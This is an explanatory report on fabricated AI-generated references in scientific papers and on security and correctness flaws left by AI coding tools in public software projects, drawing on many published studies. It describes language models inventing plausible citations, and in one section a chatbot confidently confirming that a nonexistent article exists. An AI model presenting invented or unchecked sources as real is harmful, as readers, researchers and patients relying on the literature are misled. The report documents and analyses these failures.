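In 2023, one in 2,828 papers contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. As in Zhao and colleagues' data, most affected papers had few fakes, with 91% containing one or two. But in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fabricated, and all 18 named real urologists.

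The team put the precision of its system at 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it called fabricated may be real. Practical Neurology points out that the team did not measure how many fakes the system missed. The team also could not determine what caused the fabrications. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, said that the findings were serious but that the letter left out considerable detail about its AI-assisted method.

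A month earlier, *Nature*'s news team had tried a different approach with the company Grounded AI (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*). The company randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers put out in 2025. It had used two models to write 20,000 synthetic papers to learn what AI errors look like. Its software then ranked the real publications by risk, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand.

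They confirmed that 65 of these contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the references pointed to real publications. The remaining 13 were unclear, for example because they cited regional journals in other languages. If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference.

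The true number could well be higher. The journalists did not check a few hundred other publications that the software flagged as risky, and the sample did not include small publishers, which have less money for checking. On the other hand, failing to find a work does not prove that AI invented it.

### Why the figures differ

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) counted hallucinated references in papers from computing education's main symposium. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid record and they could show that some of its details were false. The number of these references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3% of papers.

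| Count | Material | What counts as fake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers and preprints, 2020 to August 2025 | Unmatched titles above the rate before language models | About 147,000 references in 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical papers, 2023 to February 2026 | Title missing from four databases | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from 2025 | No sign of the work after a check by hand | 65 publications |
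| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers, 2024 and 2025 | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | 20 papers in 2024, 275 in 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | One computing education symposium, 2025 and 2026 | No valid record and provably false details | 3 references in 2025, 17 in 2026 |

Some of the gaps arise only because the studies count in different units. A paper with five fabricated references counts once in a tally of papers and five times in a tally of references. But Topaz's and Zhao's teams both studied PubMed Central, and their results still differ by a factor of about 27. Papers in Zhao's sample average 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% means about one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Topaz's team found one for every 195 papers at the end of 2025.

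The main reason is probably that Topaz's team could check only references with a PubMed number, the identifier that the PubMed database gives to each paper it lists. This excluded 23% of the 125.6 million references, according to HealthDay (2026). A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so a fake could enter the audit only if a person or a program had attached a real paper's number to it. Most fakes are likely to be among the references the team left out, so Topaz's figures are better evidence of the trend than of the total.

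The hand counts are closer together: 1.6% of publications in *Nature*'s sample, 2.6% for the 2025 linguistics conferences and 2.3% for the 2026 computing symposium. Zhao and colleagues put the increase in papers with at least one hallucinated reference at 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. A reasonable guess is that about one in 50 papers from 2025 contains a fabricated reference, with a higher share in some fields.

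All these figures describe papers written in 2025 or earlier. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so even Topaz's numbers for early 2026 mostly reflect 2025 models. Known court cases became less frequent during 2026, perhaps because of better models, but it is too early to say whether the same has happened in science.

### What journals do about it

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's team checked in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. This is less bad than it sounds, because many of the papers were only a few months old, and the audit was not yet public, so the publishers may not have known about the problem.

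When journals do act on invented references, they often have other reasons too. In 2026 a journal retracted an article on bias and harm in AI-driven pharmaceutical practices, according to Information for Practice's *Retraction*, a copy of the notice on a New York University site. The journal was already investigating the quality of the work and concerns that several references did not exist when somebody alerted it to possible manipulation of the peer review. The author had also used generative AI, according to the notice. Because the journal had several concerns, the case doesn't show whether the false references alone would have led to a retraction.

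In another case, a psychologist at an English hospital wanted to read two works cited in a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article on mental health after bowel surgery. Neither could be found, so a colleague asked the librarian, Jessica Waite, for help. Waite checked the cited journal issues and found different articles on those pages. She then searched for all 14 of the article's references and found that 12 did not exist.

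Anyone who looked up two of the 14 references at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one fake, so it seems that neither the reviewers nor the editors did so. The author told Retraction Watch that she had used AI among other tools and had submitted the wrong draft by mistake. She supplied a new list of 21 sources, of which the site could verify only four, and then a third list of 25 that all appeared to be real. The publisher, Springer Nature, was still investigating when the story appeared in March 2026.

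A correction can be enough when only one reference is wrong. In early 2026 Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, but he didn't recognize the cited work. Its title resembled the title of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the error in January on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and in March the journal corrected the reference to cite his preprint.

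The article was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane, one of its authors, told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped find possible references and that the team had checked them all, but the checks evidently missed at least one. He called this reference "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" and said it got in by accident during drafting. The corrected reference is to a work readers can find, but they would still have to read it to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

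### Whether a false reference damages the findings

Duane said that the corrupted citation did not affect the paper's conclusions. The bowel surgery article's author likewise said that all its claims stood and only the references had changed. This defence is stronger for papers that report their own data, because a fake citation in the introduction does not make a laboratory measurement less accurate. An article with no data of its own depends much more on its sources. If 12 of its 14 sources are fake, the claims may still be true, but the article gives readers hardly any reason to believe them. Finding real sources afterwards helps only if they support those claims, and an author who has already written the claims will be tempted to pick sources that fit.

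David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, and Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, think that whether an invented reference counts as research misconduct depends on its role in the paper. In a March 2026 paper, they single out literature reviews and studies that analyze citations, where references can serve as data. They regard it as data fabrication, and therefore misconduct, if such references don't exist and directly support the conclusions. They would not go that far for a reference in a minor role, though Hosseini thinks the journal must always publish a correction.

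Cabanac is stricter and thinks a paper with hallucinated citations should not be in the literature. He compares it to a plane "flying with inexistent bolts" and wants publishers to post a warning promptly, then decide between correction and retraction. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, went further in a commentary published alongside Topaz's letter, arguing that every paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They reasoned that authors are responsible for the whole paper and might check more carefully if they feared a retraction. Topaz disagrees. He would retract a paper when the fake references are central to its conclusions, and he thinks many of the papers with one or two fakes contain honest mistakes.

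Resnik and Hosseini's test seems right for deciding whether a finding still stands. But it is too lenient if editors use it to fix only the fake reference, because one fake casts doubt on the paper's other references. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references in total. Nearly 20% were fabricated, and 45% of the real ones contained errors. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references in actual papers tend to credit authors who are already prominent. The real references in the same papers do too, which suggests that a model picked many of those as well. When editors find one fake, it would be sensible to make the authors show that they have read all the other references.

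Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the definition of misconduct includes an element of intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether a case meets it. Intent is hard to establish when someone pasted in a model's suggestions without checking them. Sakai and colleagues add that an author may have copied a fake reference in good faith from a database such as Google Scholar, and they oppose penalties based on hallucinated references alone.

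Publishers differ in how they handle invented references. Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions that contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references, and she doesn't let those authors resubmit the work. ArXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they leave unchecked model output, including hallucinated sources, in their manuscripts.

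### From review articles to clinical guidelines

Medical evidence usually reaches patients in stages. Clinical trials cite earlier studies, systematic reviews combine the trials, and doctors and nurses consult guidelines that cite the reviews (Fortune, 2026). An error in a review can therefore affect far more treatment decisions than one in a single trial report.

Topaz's team found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, 57% more than the 10.6 per 10,000 in other types of paper. Part of the difference may be because reviews usually have longer reference lists. Even so, fabricated references are more common in the kind of paper that guideline authors rely on most.

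A fabricated trial is unlikely to get into the calculations of a careful systematic review. The reviewers need each trial's results to combine them, and they would find, as the hospital librarian did, that there is nothing to read. The danger is greater in looser reviews that summarize a field in prose. An author might cite a nonexistent study as evidence that a treatment reduces pain, and a guideline panel could then repeat the claim and cite the review. Because the review is real, the guideline's citation would pass a check. Only someone who also checked the review's own references would find the fake.

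In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz said that fake references "will end up in those guidelines". He has also said that, in further work, his team is finding them in systematic reviews and guidelines. But nobody appears to have publicly named a guideline with a recommendation that relies on a fabricated reference, or reported a case in which such a reference changed a patient's treatment.

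Other kinds of bad research do spread this way. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, a business that produces or sells fraudulent papers. Clinical guidelines, patents and policy documents frequently cite them. Those papers exist, so a guideline author can open one and find an abstract, a method and a table of results. A fabricated reference should be easier to stop, provided somebody tries to read it, because there is no paper to find.

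## How copies of an error come to look like evidence for it

The surest way to check a doubtful reference is to try to read the work, but it is quicker to search for the title and see whether other papers cite it. That usually works for real papers. For a fabricated one, the search may find only copies of the same mistake, and treating them as independent evidence is false corroboration. The lawyer in California's dog case argued this way when she defended *Marriage of Twigg* by saying that the trial court had cited it.

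The argument that such checks can go wrong has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People and programs check a claim by looking for other mentions of it.
2. Those mentions can be copies of one another.
3. Copies are not independent evidence, because anyone who copies a claim without checking it would do so whether or not it is true.
4. A search for other mentions can therefore confirm a falsehood.

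The premises might not hold in practice. If researchers opened every work they cite and took the details from it, mentions of a nonexistent paper would be rare, so a mention would be good evidence that a paper exists.

### An article that neither author wrote

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was looking at a paper submitted to a journal he edits. It cited a 2021 article under his name, "Education governance and datafication", in the *European Educational Research Journal*. He works on those subjects and had published in that journal, but he had never written the article. A Google search turned up the same title with a later year, a different journal and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva (Williamson, 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*). She and Williamson have written together, but they did not write that article either.

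Google Scholar also listed the phantom reference. The librarian Aaron Tay (2025) reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the entry had 43 citations.

Williamson found two versions of the invented reference, which don't fit well with 43 people copying a single original. Someone who pastes a reference normally takes the journal, year and page numbers along with the title. Here the title stayed the same and the other details changed, which suggests that a language model may have produced the reference more than once. Models do repeat themselves in this way. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment by Alkaissi and McFarlane, who asked ChatGPT for references on a medical topic and got five titles that did not exist. When they asked again, ChatGPT gave the same titles with different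 years and PubMed numbers. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* reports that a study of the Williamson phantom reached a similar view, finding that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

The second premise is therefore too narrow, because mentions can also match when their authors used models with the same tendencies. Such a match is no better evidence that the article exists than a copied mention is.

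Tay thinks the 43 citations probably came about in several ways. Some authors may have found the Google Scholar entry and cited it, and others may have copied the reference from another paper. Chatbots may have picked it up from web pages, or invented close variants that Google Scholar then counted as the same work. Tay does not estimate how many citations came about in each way.

There is also some evidence that people started the phantom citation. Tay saw citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Williamson and Piattoeva had published real work on related topics in 2019 and 2020, so an author could have combined two of their titles by mistake. But Tay notes that the citing papers come from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong. Also, both versions of the phantom that Williamson quotes are dated 2021 or later, so a paper published in 2019 could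 not have cited either. It may have cited a variant with an earlier year, but it seems at least as likely that the paper's date is wrong.

### How Google Scholar lists works it cannot find

The way Google Scholar counts citations can make a phantom look real. Tay explains that a citation index collects scholarly works, extracts the references from each, tries to match every reference to a work it already holds, and adds up the matches. Matching is the hard part because authors abbreviate journal names, misspell surnames and leave out details. When a reference matches nothing, an index can ignore it, but Google Scholar often creates an entry for it, with "[CITATION]" in front of the title.

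Such an entry contains only details taken from other papers' reference lists. It has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it has a citation count, which rises as more papers cite the title. These entries are useful for real works that exist only in print or that Google Scholar does not cover. Tay's own blog posts have "[CITATION]" entries because scholars have cited them. But the entry for an obscure but real book looks just like the entry for a work that does not exist.

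Han, Manoharan and colleagues write in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* that many researchers assume a paper in Google Scholar must exist, though they give no figure for how many. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper by "Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar, and Lin Yang", which at least two other papers had cited. They point out that authors can import such an entry straight into their reference-management software. The details of a nonexistent paper also turn up outside Google Scholar, which makes it easier to assume that the paper is real. Some journal websites turn each reference into a link to the reader's library, and Tay warns that the link for a nonexistent paper can open what looks like a normal catalogue record, with an option to request a copy.

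As far as Tay can tell, the databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, by contrast, show only references that match a work they hold, and create no entries for the rest. This prevents a phantom from getting its own record, but if the matching is too loose, the database may attach a false reference to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper then gets an undeserved citation, and the false reference looks sound. The commercial indexes Scopus and Web of Science let users search unmatched references, but only through features that few people know about.

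Zhao and colleagues measured how common "citation-only entries" are becoming. These references match nothing in the researchers' databases and have no paper record in Google Scholar, but Google Scholar still lists them as citations or finds them word for word in another paper. The share of such entries has risen steeply on arXiv since 2024, and the other three collections in the study show the same pattern.

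The rise shows that the amount of material for false corroboration is increasing. It is weaker evidence that people are copying that material, because the definition sets no minimum number of mentions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that Google Scholar may have picked up a fake reference solely from the article that first cited it.

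To avoid being misled by such cases, they accept an otherwise unmatched title only if Google Scholar shows at least three citations or mentions of it. The Williamson phantom would pass easily. The rule suits their audit because they preferred undercounting fakes to overcounting them, but it would be a poor way to check a single reference.

### A chatbot that confirmed the phantom

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then GPT-5.2 Instant with web search, to find the article by Williamson and Piattoeva. It answered confidently that the article existed and gave as its source a page from another journal that had cited the nonexistent article.

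The paid version, which spends longer reasoning, sometimes recognized the article as fake, but its conclusion changed with the wording of the question. When it got the answer right, it had found a post on the social network Bluesky in which the supposed authors discussed the article. Most fabricated references will have no such post, because the people they name may never hear of them and some of those people don't exist.

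This was an informal test of one phantom in late 2025, and current models may do better, but it shows that the process can happen. The chatbot looked for other mentions, found one that depended on the original error, and reported that the article was real. If an author then cites the article because the chatbot said it was real, the next search will find one more mention. Tay compares this to "citogenesis", a term the webcomic xkcd made famous, which describes an error passing from Wikipedia into published sources that Wikipedia can then cite to support it.

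Academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus are less exposed because they retrieve papers from curated databases rather than the open web. In a later test of 100 references, Tay found that such tools almost never gave false ones. So the danger depends more on whether the collection being searched includes bare mentions than on whether a program searches at all.

### Copied references before AI

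Researchers were copying each other's references long before chatbots existed. In 2003, *Read before you cite!*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, used misprints to estimate how often this happened. Its main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 gave the wrong volume, page or year. They contained only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. If every author had made a fresh mistake, nearly all the misprints would have been different.

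Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, explain how to get from these numbers to a rate of copying. Of the 196 misprints, 151 repeat an earlier one, so each original misprint led to 151/45, or about 3.4, copies. People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so they should copy correct references just as often. Each reference that somebody took from the original paper therefore has about 3.4 copies too, and the share taken from the original is

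1/(1 + 3.4) ≈ 23%

The calculation needs correcting because copiers also add new misprints. More detailed versions give a share of 15% to 22% for this paper. Across twelve well-known physics papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that authors copied about 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists.

Critics objected that some misprints, such as two swapped digits, are easier to make than others, so several authors might make the same one by chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* that a typical reference has more than fifty likely misprints. For chance to explain 78 identical ones out of 196, a single misprint would have to account for about 40% of all mistakes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some authors also repeated their own earlier misprints, and allowing for this raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database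 added errors too. When Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of the supposed misprints in the citing articles, 16 turned out to be correct. The broad finding that most authors copied still holds despite these problems.

A more serious objection is that someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they cannot rigorously prove that copiers haven't, though they think it the most natural assumption. The objection is reasonable for a famous paper, which a physicist might know well and still cite by copying the details from elsewhere. It doesn't apply to phantom references, because nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist.

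Their model also suggests that copying is very uneven. A new author who picks a reference from those already in print is more likely to come across a frequent misprint than a rare one. As a result, the number of misprints that occur K times falls roughly as 1/K², so about a quarter as many occur 20 times as occur ten times. If fabricated references spread in the same way, most will hardly recur, while a few will collect dozens of citations and look the most trustworthy to anyone who checks by searching.

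The publisher Elsevier invented a reference to show authors the format it wanted, and by 2019 it had been cited more than 500 times, according to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019). Some authors probably just forgot to delete the example from their reference lists. But of 11 recent journal articles whose full text was available, eight cited it in support of a particular statement, always an unrelated one. Numbered references may be partly to blame, because a bare "[1]" in the text makes it hard to notice that the wrong work is cited. Since all these citations presumably go back to the same formatting example, 500 of them are no better evidence that the work exists than one would be.

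Copied citations would be stronger evidence if the people copying them looked for the original first. Suppose that one author in five does, roughly in line with Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate. A phantom reference still gets four-fifths of its potential citations. Authors who look and find nothing can leave the reference out, so later readers see the papers that cite it but not the decisions to drop it.

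### How much another mention is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how copying weakens a check. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 20% of the references a reader doubts are fake, and that 90% of the real ones turn up in somebody else's bibliography. Let f be the share of fakes that turn up there too. Once the reader has found the reference in another bibliography, the chance that it is fake is

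0.2f / (0.2f + 0.8 × 0.9)

If hardly anyone copies fakes, f might be 1%. The chance is then 0.002/0.722, or about 0.3%, and the reader can reasonably stop checking. If copying raises f to 40%, the chance is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. The search still helps, because it halves the original 20%, but one in ten of the references that pass is fake, compared with about one in 360 when f is 1%.

A failed search is also weaker evidence that a reference is fake when f is higher. A doubtful reference that turns up nowhere else has a 71% chance of being fake when f is 1%, but a 60% chance when f is 40%, because more of the fakes now turn up elsewhere and pass the search.

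Finding several mentions can mislead a reader even more. When f is 40%, a real work is 2.25 times as likely to be mentioned as a fake one (0.9/0.4). A reader who found ten mentions and treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 2.25 ten times and put the chance of a fake at about one in 13,000. But if nine of the mentions were copied from the first, and authors copy fakes as readily as real references, the chance is still 10%.

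Most of this depends on f, which varies widely between fakes. It is close to zero for a title that a model has just invented and 100% for the Williamson phantom. It will tend to rise over time, as long as authors keep copying and nobody removes the false entries.

### What counts as independent confirmation

A check is independent if an error in the claim would not also make the check falsely confirm it. Opening the cited work is an independent check. Anyone who tries to open the Williamson article will fail, however many papers cite it, because the article does not exist.

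If the full text is hard to get, a reader can look at the place where the work should be. Denny and colleagues had several clues that one of their references was fake, including that no paper starts on page 974 of the conference proceedings it names. A journal's own table of contents is also useful, because the publisher compiles it from the articles in the issue rather than from other people's citations. If the reference names a real person as the author, that person will know whether they wrote the work, just as Williamson knew he hadn't written the article.

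An identification number helps only if the reader looks it up. The fake references in Alkaissi and McFarlane's experiment came with PubMed numbers, which made them look more official, but the numbers belonged to unrelated papers.

Failing to find a work is less conclusive, especially if it was only ever online. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. The paper therefore uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate dead links from links that never worked. An archived copy is independent evidence that a page existed because the archive saved the page itself, not another author's reference to it. A missing copy proves less because the archive doesn't hold every page.

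Opening a cited work to confirm that it exists will not catch an unsupported citation, which attributes a claim to a real work that does not support it. The reader has to find the relevant passage. If that passage only cites another source, the reader has to follow the citations back to the experiment, measurement or ruling on which the claim depends.

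## Faulty code and invented package names in software

A computer rejects some mistakes that a human reader would overlook, so some AI errors come to light sooner in software than in a bibliography. Others can go unnoticed for months, because a program can still run with a fault in a line that rarely executes or a security hole that nobody has tried to use.

AI errors spread through software in two ways. A flaw can stay in the file where a model wrote it and affect everyone who runs the program. People can also copy a faulty instruction, such as a command to install a package that doesn't exist, into other projects. There is far more evidence about flaws that stay in place, because most projects keep a full history of their changes. Each saved change is called a commit, and a project's files and history are together called a repository.

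### Flaws in AI-written commits

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used these histories to follow the work of five coding assistants: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. The study had four steps:

1. They searched public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub for commits that carried an AI tool's mark, such as a bot's account name or a line listing the tool as co-author.
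2. They kept repositories that at least 100 users had starred and that contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code. This left about 302,600 commits in 6,299 repositories.
3. They ran static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on each changed file as it stood just before and just after the commit. If a problem appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed, they counted it as introduced by that commit.
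4. They looked for the same problem in the latest version of the repository. Because line numbers shift as files change, they matched the type of problem and the surrounding code.

They found 484,366 issues:

| Type | Issues introduced | Share | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and maintainability | 432,748 | 89.3% | Catching every kind of error at once |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | Using a name that nothing defines |
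| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | Building file paths in an unsafe way |

About 91% of the commits introduced no issues that the analysis could detect, while the other 9% introduced an average of 17.5 each. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the issues by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm.

Most of the style issues, such as unused variables, don't make a program's output wrong, so they aren't errors in the sense used here. But the most common one, broad exception handling, matters for silent errors. When something goes wrong, a program normally raises an "exception", which stops it unless other code catches the exception and deals with it. Code that catches every exception and carries on can hide failures its author never thought of. Claude Code wrote code like this for ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, so any failure in reading a certain file would go unnoticed.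 Somebody fixed it within hours. Liu and colleagues counted 41,374 cases of broad exception handling, though some may still report the error after catching it.

Undefined names make up 82% of the correctness issues. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin wrote a function that passes on a value called "cache" without defining it. The function crashes whenever that line runs, so the error stays hidden only until someone uses the function, but the maintainer still took 42 days to fix it. Copilot made a similar mistake in a test script for Intel's librealsense when it replaced a number with a named constant without defining the constant. That error took three weeks to fix.

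A security flaw usually gives no such signal, because the program still does what ordinary users expect. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, which could let an attacker change what the query does. The feature would have worked normally for anyone who entered a real table name. The flaw remained for several weeks until the maintainer rewrote the code.

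AI tools also remove problems. The commits in the study fixed 439,817 style issues, slightly more than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. A security fix often depends on knowing where a value comes from and who controls it, while an unused variable can be removed by looking only at the code around it.

### How long the flaws last

Liu and colleagues could trace 464,900 of the issues to the latest version of their repositories, and 22.7% were still there. The oldest issues were about as likely to remain as the newest, even though maintainers had had longer to deal with them. The survival rate was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, with 28.2% and 19.4% for the two groups in between. It seems that most issues that disappear do so early, and that the rest can stay for a long time.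 However, the groups come from different projects and periods, so the comparison doesn't track the same issues over time.

The hand check suggests that the true survival rate may be higher. The accuracy figures imply that 39 of the 45 checked issues marked as surviving really had survived. Of the 54 marked as gone, nine were still there. If the software made mistakes at the same rates throughout, the survival rate would be

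0.227 × 39/45 + 0.773 × 9/54 ≈ 33%

This correction is rough because the sample is small and can't be typical of the full data. In the sample, 45% of issues were marked as surviving, compared with 22.7% overall.

The 77% of issues that disappeared can't all be credited to careful maintenance, because an issue also counts as gone if somebody deletes or rewrites its file for another reason. The reason makes no difference to people who run the latest version.

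The study breaks survival down by age but not by type, so it leaves out the most important figure, the survival rate for security issues. These are less than 5% of the total, so the overall rate could be 22.7% whether all of them survived or none did. One security issue known to have survived came from a Devin commit in December 2024. The commit added a web request with no time limit, so the program may wait forever if the other server does not answer. The request was still in the project's latest version when Liu and colleagues checked.

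These results show that AI-marked commits leave many flaws in established projects. They do not show that AI code is worse than human code, because Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group. They chose not to include one because developers often use AI without marking it, so supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI work. Earlier research they cite found that problems in human-written code can also last a long time.

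### Comparing AI code with human code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, got around this problem by searching GitHub for comments in which programmers said that code came from an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They identified the function or file each comment referred to, then looked for up to two pieces of human code from the same repository, in the same language and of similar length. The human code had to date from before the repository's first known use of AI, but from when the project was already mature. This gave them 36,855 AI-written functions and other small units, and 7,471 AI-written files, each with at least one human match.

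The AI code triggered 10.04 warnings per 1,000 lines from CodeQL, a tool that looks for defects and security problems, compared with 13.56 for the human code. About 70% of that difference came from unused or ineffective code, which is harmless. It accounted for 44.6% of the warnings about AI code and 51.0% of those about human code, or roughly 4.5 and 6.9 per 1,000 lines. The rates of high-risk warnings were almost equal, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for the AI code and 0.520 for the human code.

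The results were equal overall but differed by language. AI code had more high-risk warnings in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. It also had relatively more exception-handling problems, which fits the pattern Liu and colleagues found.

Mao and colleagues also found that 26.6% of lines in human code duplicated code in another file, compared with 13.2% in AI code. A flaw in duplicated code has to be fixed in several places, and a maintainer who fixes one copy may not know about the others. So within a project, a flaw in AI code may have fewer copies than one in human code.

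In the first week after a commit, AI and human code needed similar amounts of further work. Over 30 and 90 days, the AI code was edited more and was slightly more likely to need a fix, though a small share of cases accounted for much of the extra work. It took an average of 28 days for a developer other than the original author to change the AI code, compared with 11 for human code. That could delay the discovery of mistakes, since a second person is more likely to question something the author takes for granted. But more editing may mean that people found problems sooner, or that the code was in a part of the project under active development.

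This is better evidence than a study with no human-written code for comparison, but the AI code it covers is unusual. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment may check its work more carefully than people who don't, and the code had already passed whatever review its project required. Most of it is also chatbot output that somebody pasted into a file, and an agent that writes whole features by itself may make different mistakes.

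Together, the two studies suggest that accepted AI code is about as risky per line as human code, at least as far as automatic tools can measure. The number of flaws can still rise steeply because AI lets people produce far more code, while the number of people available to find those flaws may stay the same. In Liu and colleagues' data, the number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 in February 2026.

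The problem persists in newer models. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in October that progress was slow, with Claude and GPT-6 at the top of the ranking.

### What review lets through

On GitHub, a contributor usually proposes a change in a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code or close. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) studied how well this review works for security-related pull requests from AI agents. They used keywords and then a language model to select 675 such requests from 33,596 made by agents. They scanned the code before and after each proposed change with Semgrep, one of the tools that Liu and colleagues used.

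The agents introduced at least one new security warning in 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%). The most common warnings were about inefficient text-matching patterns that can make a program hang, followed by commands that an attacker might be able to alter. Many of these pull requests were meant to make the software safer.

Maintainers merged 354 of the pull requests and closed 219 without merging, and 102 were still open. Adding up the results for the individual agents shows how little the warnings affected these decisions:

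| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new security warning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14.4% |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 | 13.2% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 23.5% |

Among the pull requests that had reached a decision, maintainers merged 64% of those with a warning and 61% of those without. Review may still have filtered out some real flaws, because some warnings are false alarms, and a maintainer who knows the project may have correctly judged them harmless. Review may also work better on the worst cases, since maintainers rejected the pull request with the most warnings, which had 109.

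The reasons for rejection also suggest that maintainers seldom rejected pull requests because of security flaws. Maintainers gave no explanation for 38.8% of the closed pull requests, and another 12.3% closed after inactivity, sometimes automatically. They cited new bugs or broken functions in 10.5% of cases and distrust of AI-written code in only 1.8%. Some of the unexplained rejections may have been about security, but without a stated reason, neither the contributor nor the agent's developer could learn from them.

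Rabbi and colleagues did not compare the agents with human contributors, so their results can't show whether maintainers are more lenient with AI. The pull requests also date from before August 2025, so they can't show how maintainers treat the work of current agents.

### Tracing a vulnerability back to an AI tool

Warnings from static analysis are only possible problems. A published vulnerability is much better evidence, because somebody has found the flaw, described it and usually fixed it. Public databases list these flaws, many under a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tries to identify which of these flaws came from AI-written code. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want to an AI tool and accept the code after reading little or none of it.

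The project works backwards from the repair. As Vibe Security Radar explains its method, it

1. collects security advisories from public databases;
2. finds the commit that fixed each vulnerability;
3. uses the project's history to find which earlier commit wrote the lines that the fix had to change;
4. checks that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address;
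5. has a language model study the vulnerability and judge whether the AI-marked commit really caused it.

The last step is necessary because the history shows only the last change to each line. Without it, a commit that merely reformatted a faulty line would be identified as the source of a flaw that was already there.

By 24 March 2026 the project had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Some were mistakes that would not have shown up in ordinary use. In two versions of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, one of the chat plugins let people in, instead of keeping them out, when its list of permitted users was empty. Another vulnerability was in wolfSSL, an encryption library. An attacker needs physical access to the device to exploit it, but other developers build such libraries into their own products, so a flaw in one can spread widely without anybody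 copying it by hand.

The project linked fewer than one in 500 of the 46,831 advisories it scanned to AI, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities AI causes. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, which the project needs to trace a vulnerability's origin. Even where there is a fix, a commit with no AI mark may still contain AI code. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the remaining cases were not necessarily human-written, because his team could only say that it had not detected AI involvement in them.

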